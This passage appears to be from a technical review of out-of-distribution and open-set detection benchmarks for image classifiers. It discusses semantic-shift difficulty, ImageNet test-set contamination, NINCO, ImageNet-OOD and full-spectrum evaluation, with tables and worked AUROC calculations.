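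Vaze and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 with the negative maximum logit as the score, $S(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$. For birds, cars and aircraft, they pretrained the network on photographs of scenes rather than on ImageNet, which contains some of the classes meant to be new. The table gives AUROC in percent, with medium and hard classes combined under "hard". The car scores come from the same test in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024).

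| Known set | Easy new classes | Hard new classes | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 88.3 | 79.3 | 9.0 |
| Cars | 94.0 | 82.2 | 11.8 |
| Aircraft | 90.7 | 82.3 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.7 | 72.8 | 5.9 |

Detection is worse on the hard classes in all four parts. The number of new classes matters far less. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly drawn new ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points.

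In the bird results, average precision, the metric that Ahmed and Courville preferred, also declines gradually, from 67.1% for the easy species to 58.2% for the medium ones and 47.2% for the hard ones. The three groups contain 915, 1,004 and 991 pictures, so random scoring would give an average precision of 24 to 26% on each, and group size can't explain the decline. Image statistics can't easily explain it either, because all the pictures come from one collection. These results are better evidence than OpenOOD's that resemblance itself makes new classes hard to detect, although they come from one type of network.

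*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses a finer scale than earlier work, grading new classes by whether they are one to seven steps away from the known ones in a taxonomy. It argues that comparisons between detection scores need to take this distance into account.

### More accurate classifiers detect more, up to a point

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class pictures labeled correctly, were also better at noticing new classes. Across five standard tests and three training methods, the correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

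That figure overstates the effect of accuracy because it combines results from different datasets. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from unfamiliar digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects, so the two measures would rise together even if accuracy had no effect.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on a single dataset, in which Vaze and colleagues trained a small network on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes and tested whether it could detect images from the other 180 as new. Longer training, more varied pictures and other standard improvements raised accuracy on the known classes from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC for detecting new ones from 69.6 to 83.0.

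Earlier papers measured their progress against a published MSP baseline of 57.7 on this test, which came from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. Training for 100 passes instead raised MSP to 68.9. When Vaze and colleagues applied the same improvements to the maximum-logit baseline and to ARPL+CS, one of the best specialised methods, the average difference between the two on the standard tests was 0.03 points.

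Detection still depends on more than accuracy. In the Tiny ImageNet experiment, doubling the training time and improving the learning-rate schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 of AUROC. Later, a gradual start to training and label smoothing (aiming for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class) added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 of AUROC.

Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on the length of the feature vector, which grows much longer for known classes than for new ones as training goes on. Long vectors reduce the training loss on pictures that the network classifies correctly, but short ones limit the loss when several classes seem possible. A better classifier therefore produces a larger difference in length between clear and ambiguous pictures, and pictures of new classes tend to be ambiguous to the network. The softmax removes much of this difference,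 which is still present in the logits.

On ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and detection across many architectures is 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family it is at least 0.99 for both. The correlation therefore holds on hard classes, but accurate networks don't necessarily detect them well. The ResNet-50 in the table labels 78.8% of known pictures correctly, but its AUROC on hard new classes is 72.8. Vaze and colleagues' car classifier is 97.1% accurate, which leaves little room for improvement, yet its AUROC on hard new cars is only 82.2.

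### Severity levels set by the model's own confidence

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, grade new classes in a different way. They build a separate test for each classifier:

1. Take the classes of ImageNet-21K and remove those in ImageNet-1K, along with their broader and narrower terms, duplicates, and objects that are part of a known object or contain one. "Bear" has to go, for example, because "brown bear" is a known class.
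2. Keep 200 pictures of each remaining class, 150 for estimating its difficulty and 50 for testing.
3. Average the classifier's confidence over the 150 pictures. This average is the severity of the class:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{x \in E_y} \kappa(x)$$

Here $E_y$ is the set of estimation pictures for class $y$, and $\kappa$ is the confidence score, which in the main results is the maximum softmax probability.

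4. Sort the classes by severity and slide a window of 1,000 classes along the list.
5. Pick eleven windows at equal intervals, from the lowest severity (level 0) to the highest (level 10), and measure AUROC on the test pictures in each.

Galil and colleagues tested 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers this way. Detection got worse for all of them as severity increased, and it was close to chance at level 10.

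The method would produce a fall of this kind even if a network's confidence varied randomly among new classes, regardless of their resemblance to known ones. Sorting the classes by confidence would still put the ones the network was most confident about at level 10, and a detector based on the same confidence would then miss them. Keeping the test pictures separate prevents a few unrepresentative pictures from deciding a class's level, but it doesn't remove this effect.

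The tree distances in the Semantic Shift Benchmark don't depend on any network, so they could have been unrelated to detection. The 5.9-point drop on ImageNet is therefore evidence about the effect of resemblance, unlike the much larger drop with severity. The severity results do show how bad the worst cases are, since each of the 525 classifiers has about a thousand unfamiliar classes that it can barely distinguish from its known ones by confidence. The hard ImageNet split also has 1,000 classes, but its AUROC is 72.8, well above chance. Tree distance therefore seems to capture only part of what makes a class hard for a given network.

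The networks also disagree about which classes are hard. Most new classes appear at every severity level for at least one classifier, and Galil and colleagues conclude that difficulty usually depends on the model. This result is weaker than it sounds, because with 525 classifiers, one unusual network per level is enough to produce it. ImageNet-O, which was built to fool a ResNet-50, supports the conclusion more clearly, because all the other classifiers do better on it than the ResNet-50.

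### One black line

Some classes are hard for every network. The monarch butterfly is a known class from ImageNet-1K. The viceroy, a species from ImageNet-21K, closely resembles it but has a black line across its hindwing that the monarch lacks. All the classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

A network can separate monarchs from the other 999 known classes without checking for that line, because the viceroy isn't one of them. Some of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where they presumably saw images labeled as viceroys. They still made the same mistake after being fine-tuned on the 1,000 known classes, perhaps because telling the two species apart no longer affected their training loss.

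The viceroy can be recognised from a good photograph, but Galil and colleagues also kept pairs such as a billiard cue ball and a ping-pong ball, which differ mainly in what people use them for. Detectors may do poorly on such pairs because the picture contains too little information to tell the objects apart. The code from Galil and colleagues lets users leave these pairs out.

### Which training choices helped

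Galil and colleagues tested what improves detection by comparing pairs of networks with the same architecture and training except for one change. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, helped most at nearly all levels above 3. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also helped, and it helped more than distillation at levels 0 to 3. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to cause errors, made no useful difference.

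The benefit of ImageNet-21K pretraining needs a caveat, because the pretraining data includes many of the classes that count as new in the test. The same problem affects some of the vision transformers. A group of them outperformed every other architecture, and ViT-L/32-384 was the best network at every level. Vaze and colleagues also found that their own vision transformer did better than its accuracy predicted, but they point out that it had been pretrained on categories from the "unseen" sets. The amount of training data can't fully explain the transformers' results, since Galil and colleagues found that other transformers trained on similar amounts did much worse.

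Accuracy was the best single predictor of how well a classifier detected new classes. Its rank correlation with AUROC was between 0.6 and 0.73 at severity levels 0 to 8, but fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers. For those classifiers, a better predictor was how well their confidence separated correct answers from errors on known classes, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77. Choosing the most accurate model is a reasonable first step, but accuracy is a weaker guide to detection when all the candidates are already accurate.

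How much a score helps also depends on the severity level. ODIN, which slightly alters each picture and softens the softmax before reading the confidence, improved ViT-L/32-384 by 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10, but it made some other networks worse.

### New classes and changed appearance on the same network

Wang and colleagues compared semantic shift with covariate shift. For semantic shift, they used the new classes in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For covariate shift, they used ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to pictures of known classes, and ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in paintings and other artistic forms. In their test, unlike a full-spectrum one, a detector should flag both kinds of shift. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

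| Score | Easy new classes | Hard new classes | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 80.16 | 75.01 | 64.63 | 80.53 |
| Maximum logit | 80.28 | 75.05 | 67.92 | 86.71 |
| Energy | 79.76 | 74.96 | 68.05 | 87.04 |

All three scores separate artistic versions of known classes from ordinary photographs better than they separate new classes. With energy, the gap between ImageNet-R and the hard new classes is 12 points. A system meant to ignore style and detect new objects should separate the new classes better.

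Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy because both use the length of the feature vector and give steadier results than the alternatives. On ImageNet, though, the advantage of these two scores over MSP comes entirely from covariate shift, and on hard new classes the three scores differ by less than 0.1 points. The advantage also disappears under Wang and colleagues' own measure, which counts a decision as correct if the system accepts a picture and labels it correctly, or flags one it would have mislabelled. Averaged over all thresholds, MSP gets 0.661, the maximum logit 0.658 and energy 0.655.

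They also trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activation at four depths to see where in the network new pictures differ from known ones. House numbers produced unusual activations in the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, but looked more like known pictures in the later layers. The unusual early activations may be why Lee and colleagues detected so many house numbers by combining several layers. The six remaining CIFAR-10 classes produced normal activations early and began to differ only in the later layers. The early layers therefore help little in detecting new classes that share the low-level statistics of the known ones.

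Wang and colleagues report that accuracy and detection are inversely related on large datasets. This is weak evidence against the positive correlation found earlier across hundreds of networks, because they compared only four training methods, two of which use outliers. Their result therefore reflects the effects of those methods more than the quality of the classifier.

Outlier exposure gave the most uneven results. On CIFAR-10, training with 300,000 random images as outliers raised MSP's average AUROC on six unrelated datasets from 93.4 to 98.6. On the test with 20 known and 180 new Tiny ImageNet classes, it lowered AUROC from 79.8 to 78.7. On hard new aircraft classes, ordinary training with the maximum logit scored 82.6, while outlier exposure scored 79.2 with scene photographs as outliers and 66.6 with images from YFCC15M, a large general photo collection.

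To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured the average distance in feature space from each test set's pictures to their nearest outliers. Detection got worse as that distance grew. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the training pictures closest to a novel picture were usually outliers, but on the large datasets they often were not. Wang and colleagues conclude that suitable outliers are hard to find for large, realistic problems, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found on OpenOOD.

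## Cleaned test sets: whether the failure is an artefact

All the scores so far are valid only if the novel pictures are in fact novel. If a set of supposedly new classes includes pictures of cars, a detector that correctly treats them as known loses points. This error is especially likely in near-OOD sets, because their classes are similar to the known ones.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked whether popular out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet-1K contained objects from ImageNet-1K's own classes. Sometimes a whole class overlapped with one in ImageNet-1K. Places, a set of scene photographs, has the class "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has the class "hay". In other cases the class was new but the picture also contained a known object, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in the texture class "striped".

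### What contamination does to a perfect detector

Suppose a tester collects 100 supposedly novel pictures for the road classifier. Sixty show tractors, but 40 show ordinary cars that the tester filed under "convertible" and took for a new class. A perfect detector scores every tractor above every known picture. It has no reason to score the 40 cars differently from known cars, so each of them beats a random known picture half the time:

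$$\text{AUROC} = 0.6 \times 100\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 80\%$$

In general, a contaminated share $c$ limits a perfect detector to $1 - c/2$.

A detector that makes no mistakes does even worse on FPR95. A threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures also accepts about 38 of the 40 cars among the 100 supposedly novel pictures, so FPR95 (the share of novel pictures accepted) is 38%. Under OpenOOD v1.5's convention, the threshold must flag 95 of those 100 pictures, which means all 60 tractors and 35 of the cars. It then also flags about 35 in every 40 known pictures, so FPR95 (the share of known pictures flagged) is 87.5%.

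Real detectors can exceed these limits because the known object in a contaminated picture is often small or half hidden. A detector that overlooks the object flags the picture as novel, which the test counts as correct. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer was marked wrong for recognising the pole, a known class, while a ResNet-50 was marked right because it recognised nothing.

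### How much of each test set was known

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from each set and left out the unclear ones. They also released cleaned samples, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) later used these to compare scores before and after cleaning. The table combines results from both papers. The last two columns give FPR95 (the share of novel pictures accepted) for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, with the best of 21 detectors in each case.

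| Test set | Pictures with a known object | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Galil and colleagues' set | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
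| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning lowers the error rate on all eleven sets, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. At least for this network, then, close to half of the apparent misses on these sets came from labelling errors.

In SSB-hard, one of OpenOOD's two near sets for ImageNet, 41.6% of the pictures show known classes, so a perfect detector would get an AUROC of about 79. Two of the three far sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, are almost clean, so label errors made the gap between near and far look wider than it was. For MSP on the ResNet-50, the gap is 9.2 points on OpenOOD, but 5.3 points when the only near set is NINCO, which Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand.

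Cleaning has the opposite effect on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Its easy ImageNet classes are more contaminated than its hard ones, which hid part of the difference between them. On the full sets, EVA02-L's error rates differ by only 3 points, and its AUROC is higher on the hard classes (92.7 against 92.1). On the cleaned samples, it accepts 7.3% of the easy pictures and 24.0% of the hard ones, and its AUROC is 98.6 on the easy classes and 94.4 on the hard ones. The samples contain only 151 easy and 208 hard pictures, but the sampling error on the 16.7-point difference in error rates is about 7 points either way. Removing the label errors therefore strengthens the case that resemblance makes new classes hard to detect.

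ImageNet-1K-OOD's classes were drawn at random from ImageNet-21K rather than chosen as close relatives of the training classes, yet its cleaned sample is harder than SSB-hard's. This is a further sign that tree distance is only a rough guide to difficulty.

### Why filtering by class name didn't work

Galil and colleagues had removed the broader and narrower terms of every known class, but 38% of their pictures still contained known objects. Part of the problem is the class tree, which places "police dog" neither above nor below any dog breed, although most of the pictures in that class show German shepherds, a known class. Even with a correct tree, known objects could still appear in the background.

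This probably affected their severity levels too. A class full of German shepherds would get high confidence from any good classifier and end up near the top of the severity scale. A perfect detector would score 50% on it, so some of the near-chance results at level 10 may reflect correct behaviour.

The amount of contamination also depends on how novelty is defined. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a picture as novel only if it contains no known object, even in the background. By that rule, a picture of a tractor with a car parked behind it isn't novel, although the vehicle using the detector may need to notice the tractor. One of their examples shows a flying fox, which is a new class, with oranges, a known class, behind it. They fault the test for penalising a classifier that recognised the oranges and raised no alarm, but someone looking for new animals would call that a miss.

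EVA02-L reaches an AUROC of 92.7 on the full SSB-hard set, well above the limit of 79, so the detector flags many of the pictures the audit counted as known. It may be responding to the new main object in those pictures. The network had also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes.

The 41.6% figure comes from one sample of 400 pictures, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Rozumnyi and colleagues reused that sample and did not recount it. *COSTARR* (2025) inspected pictures on which two detectors disagreed and partly confirmed the audit for Places. *ICONIC-444* (2026) still lists contamination as a weakness of ImageNet tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) checked for a different fault, trained classes in the data used to fit the detector, and found no such leak in the usual construction of image benchmarks.

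Researchers have been slow to change their practice. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) note that the group of test sets that includes Places is still widely used. The toolkit paper *probly* (2026) still describes SSB-hard's classes as disjoint from ImageNet-1K, although it also describes NINCO as a fix for known contamination in existing ImageNet test sets.

### NINCO: 5,879 pictures checked by hand

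Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a clean and difficult test set without looking at every picture, since a program able to filter out the known objects would already have solved the problem. They built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) as follows:

1. They picked candidate classes from existing collections and websites, aiming for variety and difficulty. More than half came from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs.
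2. They checked each candidate against every keyword of the known classes, using dictionary definitions, biological taxonomies and Wikipedia. Sumatran orangutans had to go. The Latin name attached to ImageNet's orangutan class covers only the Bornean species, but its other keywords cover both.
3. They inspected every picture themselves, with a classifier's five best guesses on screen to remind them of the 1,000 known classes. They discarded any picture with a visible or possible known object, and any in which the new object was missing.

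The cleaned test set has 64 classes. They tested eleven detection methods on it and averaged FPR95, the share of novel pictures accepted, over the classes so that each class counts equally. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-50 and two versions of the same vision transformer, one pretrained on ImageNet-21K and one trained only on ImageNet-1K.

| Detector | ViT, pretrained | ViT, ImageNet-1K only | ResNet-50 |
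| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 51.9% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 68.1% | 77.9% |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 65.8% | 97.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 62.7% | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 60.0% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Cosine | 46.0% | 68.7% | 63.0% |

Relative Mahalanobis takes the picture's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the average of all training pictures. Cosine measures the angle between the picture's features and the average features of the nearest class.

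As on OpenOOD, the Mahalanobis score does well on a transformer and badly on the ResNet-50. Only relative Mahalanobis and the cosine scores beat MSP fairly consistently across networks. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps most when the detector uses the features, but the type of pretraining matters. Several of the most accurate networks did poorly.

Acceptance rates varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. The best combination, the pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted no pictures of sweet peas or California pitcher plants. But it accepted most pictures from several classes that classifiers often confuse with another class: 98% of Galápagos fur seals (confused with sea lions), 91% of cat-faced spiders (barn spiders), 84% of doughnuts (bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (burritos).

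Label errors can't explain these misses, because Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked every picture. The fur seal photographs also contain enough information to tell the animals from sea lions. A transformer trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the photographs as fur seals and 6% as sea lions. The detector that missed them used a network pretrained on those classes and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 known ones, much like the networks that mistook viceroys for monarchs.

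### Black frames and other simple pictures

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of synthetic pictures, including plain black, white or grey frames, coloured stripes, blobs and several kinds of noise. Any detector should reject these easily, so they suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures in that set.

Many detectors failed, including some that did well on photographs. The Mahalanobis score, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, which combines features with logits, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey frame, while MSP rejected them all. The pretrained transformer with the Mahalanobis score passed, so the failures come from particular pairings of score and network.

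Failing to flag a black frame is a practical problem for a system in use, because a broken or covered camera can produce one. An average over photographs would not reveal this failure, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately.

### ImageNet-OOD: new classes from the same source

NINCO removes known objects but not every difference in how people collected the pictures. Most of its photographs come from outside ImageNet, and a detector might pick up on the change of source. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, made this criticism and built a set from ImageNet-21K itself, whose pictures went through the same collection process as the known ones. (This is William Yang, not the Yang of the first OpenOOD.)

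They removed the known classes from ImageNet-21K, along with all their broader and narrower terms. They also removed everything under "organism", because the class hierarchy is unreliable there. For example, "herbivore" isn't listed above "cattle". Next they dropped classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of a known one. If the only known classes are dog and vehicle, the network may have learned "animal" and "vehicle", and might treat a cat as an unusual animal rather than a new class. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures, which left 31,807.

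These rules make ImageNet-OOD clean, but they also exclude many of the closest relatives of the training classes, such as fur seals and spiders. ImageNet-OOD therefore tests whether detectors recognise new classes when image style provides few clues, and NINCO is the better test of close resemblance.

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the results. The table compares AUROC on ImageNet-OOD with AUROC on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source.

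| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats MSP by even one point. The very low scores of the worst detectors may be partly due to their settings, which Yang and colleagues took from the original papers. OpenOOD tuned its settings for each known set, and ReAct beat MSP there on a ResNet-50.

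Even the maximum logit's small advantage was of doubtful value. Yang and colleagues found that it ranked the new classes almost exactly as MSP did. Its advantage came from giving more familiar scores to pictures of known classes that the classifier had mislabelled. When they tested how well each detector flagged every picture the classifier got wrong, MSP led by 86.9 to 84.1.

### What the newer scores respond to

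OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in both classes and source, so the table alone can't show that image style produced the earlier gains. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic pictures of known classes.

To measure visual distance independently of the detectors and ImageNet, they used features from a network trained without labels on a separate photo collection. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by each picture's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K picture. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct all detected the artistic pictures of known objects in ImageNet-R better than the photographs of new objects in ImageNet-OOD, by a statistically significant margin. When the detectors had to tell the two sets apart directly, MSP had an AUROC of 48.0 and energy had 38.9, which means that energy usually rated the artwork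 as more novel than the photographs of new objects.

For example, MSP and three newer scores all ranked one picture of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in slightly, the classifier was still 98% confident and MSP still ranked the picture as more familiar than 95% of the novel images, but ReAct and ViM ranked it as more familiar than only about 61%.

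They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about any class, so no picture should seem more familiar than another, and AUROC should be 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred pictures as novel and noisy ones as familiar. Some of their response to blur and noise must therefore come from simple image statistics.

So part of the progress on older tests was probably in detecting a change of source or style. New classes can still be detected on clean data. Rozumnyi and colleagues' best results with EVA02-L are an AUROC of 96.7 on NINCO and 96.2 on ImageNet-OOD, compared with 86.5 and 85.6 for a ResNet-50.

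Detectors still miss more of NINCO's pictures than of the other two sets. With the best detector for each set, the ResNet-50 accepts 59% of NINCO's pictures as in-distribution, but only 31% of the iNaturalist plants and 45% of OpenImage-O. For EVA02-L, the figures are 17%, 1% and 6%.

### New classes hidden among the known ones

ImageNet also has the opposite error, because its validation set, which is commonly used as the known data, contains pictures of new classes. A 2026 project, ReImageNet, checked the labels of all 50,000 validation pictures and assigned no known class to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these using reverse image search, a language model's descriptions and lists of easily confused classes. They accepted a picture as novel only if the annotators agreed on what it showed.

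They found 655 novel pictures from 522 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 pictures contained a known object, and they could not decide whether the other 980 did. Checking by hand is also unreliable. Of the 474 pictures that ReImageNet's annotators had explicitly placed outside the known classes, 197 contained a known object.

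The 655 pictures are far harder to detect than those in NINCO. EVA02-L accepts at least 65% of them as known with every detector, whereas its best detector accepts only 17% of NINCO. Across eight supervised networks and 21 detectors, the lowest acceptance rate for the 655 pictures is 64.4%. The sampling error is under 4 percentage points, and the pictures come from the same collection as the known ones, so neither chance nor a change of source explains the result.

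These pictures are a biased sample of novelty, since the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled each one. More than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The training pictures came from a similar labelling process and presumably contain the same mistakes, so some networks may have learned from examples that a Denison barb is an electric ray. A detector built on such a network would fail to flag the fish as novel because its training labels were wrong.

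## Blur, noise and style: known objects that look different

Most of the tests so far measure whether a detector flags new classes. Researchers disagree about what it should do with a blurred photograph of a known class, such as dogs. Full-spectrum detection requires it to accept the picture, while failure detection requires it to flag the picture only if the classifier mislabels it. Other researchers want it to flag any picture whose appearance has shifted, even if the label is right.

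The table applies the three rules to four pictures from the road classifier. The scores are invented, and the detector flags any picture that scores 0.4 or higher.

| Picture | Classifier's label | Score | Full-spectrum detection | Failure detection | Shift detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear car | Car | 0.1 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Slightly blurred car | Car | 0.3 | Accept | Accept | Flag |
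| Tractor | Truck | 0.5 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Badly blurred car | Bus | 0.7 | Accept | Flag | Flag |

The detector flags the two pictures the classifier mislabelled, the tractor and the badly blurred car, so its AUROC as a failure detector is 100%. In a full-spectrum test, the same scores give an AUROC of 67% because the blurred car ranks above the tractor, so any threshold that catches the tractor also flags the car.

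Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept the blurred car. They say the main goal of machine learning is to cope with data that differs from the training set, and a detector that rejects all such data works against that goal. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting photographs of dogs and cars wouldn't mark a blurred dog as unknown.

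*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that detectors should be judged by how well they catch the classifier's errors. It holds that expecting errors only from new classes is unrealistic in most applications, since changes that don't affect the correct label also cause errors. It also identifies four separate research fields that try to catch classifier failures, each with its own metrics and baselines.

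One argument for flagging every shift comes from equipment monitoring. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* that in some specialised imaging, a change in image statistics can mean the system is failing. An operator would want to know that even if the classifier still classifies images correctly.

Because of this disagreement, the same pictures count as known in some papers and as out-of-distribution in others. Zhang and colleagues count ImageNet-R, which contains artistic versions of ImageNet classes, as known. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treat it as something to detect. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) runs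 OpenOOD's post-hoc detectors on covariate shifts and argues that detectors should flag them because the network's output may be unreliable. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses photographs from the ObjectNet collection as shifted pictures that a detector must accept. The ImageNet-OOD finding that newer scores react more to artwork than to new objects therefore counts in favor of those scores under some of these papers' definitions and against them under others.

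### What happens when shifted pictures join the known side

Yang and colleagues built three full-spectrum tests. In one, the classifier learns handwritten digits, and house numbers also count as known, although they count as novel in the CIFAR tests. The energy score failed on this test because it rated every group as known, including the novel clothing, textures and scenes.

OpenOOD v1.5 runs the test at a larger scale. It keeps the novel pictures from the standard ImageNet-1K test and adds three sets of shifted pictures to the known ones. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 pictures from ImageNet-C, spread evenly across its 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, and used all of ImageNet-R and all of ImageNet-V2, a later collection of ordinary photographs of the same classes. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50. GradNorm scores a picture by the size of the network's gradients, and SHE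 compares the picture's features with a stored pattern for each class.

| Detector | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 85.23 | 72.32 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 90.25 | 83.49 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 90.92 | 83.04 |

The near scores of most methods fall by more than 10 points, and Zhang and colleagues report a similar trend for the far scores.

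These figures understate how badly the detectors handle shifted pictures, because almost half of the known side still consists of ordinary ones. ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures and ImageNet-V2 has 10,000, so the test has 45,000 ordinary known pictures and 50,000 shifted ones. AUROC is an average over pairs, so MSP's near score for the shifted pictures alone follows from the two scores in the table:

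$$\frac{95 \times 60.79 - 45 \times 76.02}{50} \approx 47$$

This is below chance, meaning that slightly more than half the time, MSP gives a higher novelty score to a shifted picture of a known class than to a picture of a new class that resembles the known ones. The same calculation for the far sets gives about 61.

ImageNet-R supplies 60% of the shifted pictures and ImageNet-C only 20%, so the drop is stronger evidence about artistic style than about blur and noise.

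### Most of the shifted pictures are also misclassified

The ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.18% of the ordinary known pictures but only 54.35% of all the known pictures in the full-spectrum test, which include shifted ones. These figures imply that it labels about 35% of the shifted pictures correctly. Flagging one of the other 65% counts as an error in a full-spectrum test but as correct in a failure-detection test.

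No single detector can both flag all of the classifier's mistakes and perfectly separate known classes from new ones. Suppose a detector flagged every picture that the classifier mislabels, including every picture of a new class, and nothing else. In the full-spectrum test, 54% of the pictures of known classes would score below every novel one and the other 46% would tie with them, so the detector would get an AUROC of only 77%. A perfect full-spectrum detector would flag none of the roughly 43,000 pictures of known classes that the classifier gets wrong.

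The choice of target also changes which score looks best. MSP has the lowest full-spectrum results in the table, yet on ImageNet-OOD it did better than the newer scores when the target was every picture the classifier mislabelled. This makes sense because a classifier's confidence tends to fall when an error is likely, whatever the cause.

If the detector is the system's only protection against misclassifying blurred or unusual pictures, many of these supposed false alarms are useful, so a low full-spectrum score is not a fault.

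### Attempts to ignore appearance

Yang and colleagues proposed a score, SEM, that subtracts the effect of style. It assumes that a picture's features $x$ contain a part $x_s$ that depends on the object and a part $x_n$ that depends on style, and that the two are independent. Then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, and with a high score again meaning "novel", the score is

$$S_{\text{SEM}}(x) = -\log p(x_s) = \log p(x_n) - \log p(x)$$

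Yang and colleagues estimate $p(x)$ from the network's last features. They estimate $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, because these statistics reflect style more than content. They also fine-tune the network to separate the styles of ordinary training pictures from those of artificially blended ones.

Suppose a clear car has $\log p(x) = -20$ and a style term of $\log p(x_n) = -5$, which gives a score of 15. Blur might lower both terms by, say, 10, to −30 and −15, so the score is still 15. A clear tractor might also have $\log p(x) = -30$, but its style term is still −5, so its score is 25. A detector that used $\log p(x)$ alone would give the tractor and the blurred car the same score.

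SEM clearly beat the existing detectors on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests. Its weakness is that it relies on object and style being independent. In real photographs the two often go together, as ships and blue backgrounds do, and subtracting the style then also removes some information about the object.

Among the methods in OpenOOD v1.5, MOS has the smallest drop in near score, from 72.85 to 66.17, which is less than half of MSP's drop. MOS sorts the individual classes into broader groups. However, it starts about three points below MSP on the standard test, so its small drop partly reflects that lower starting score.

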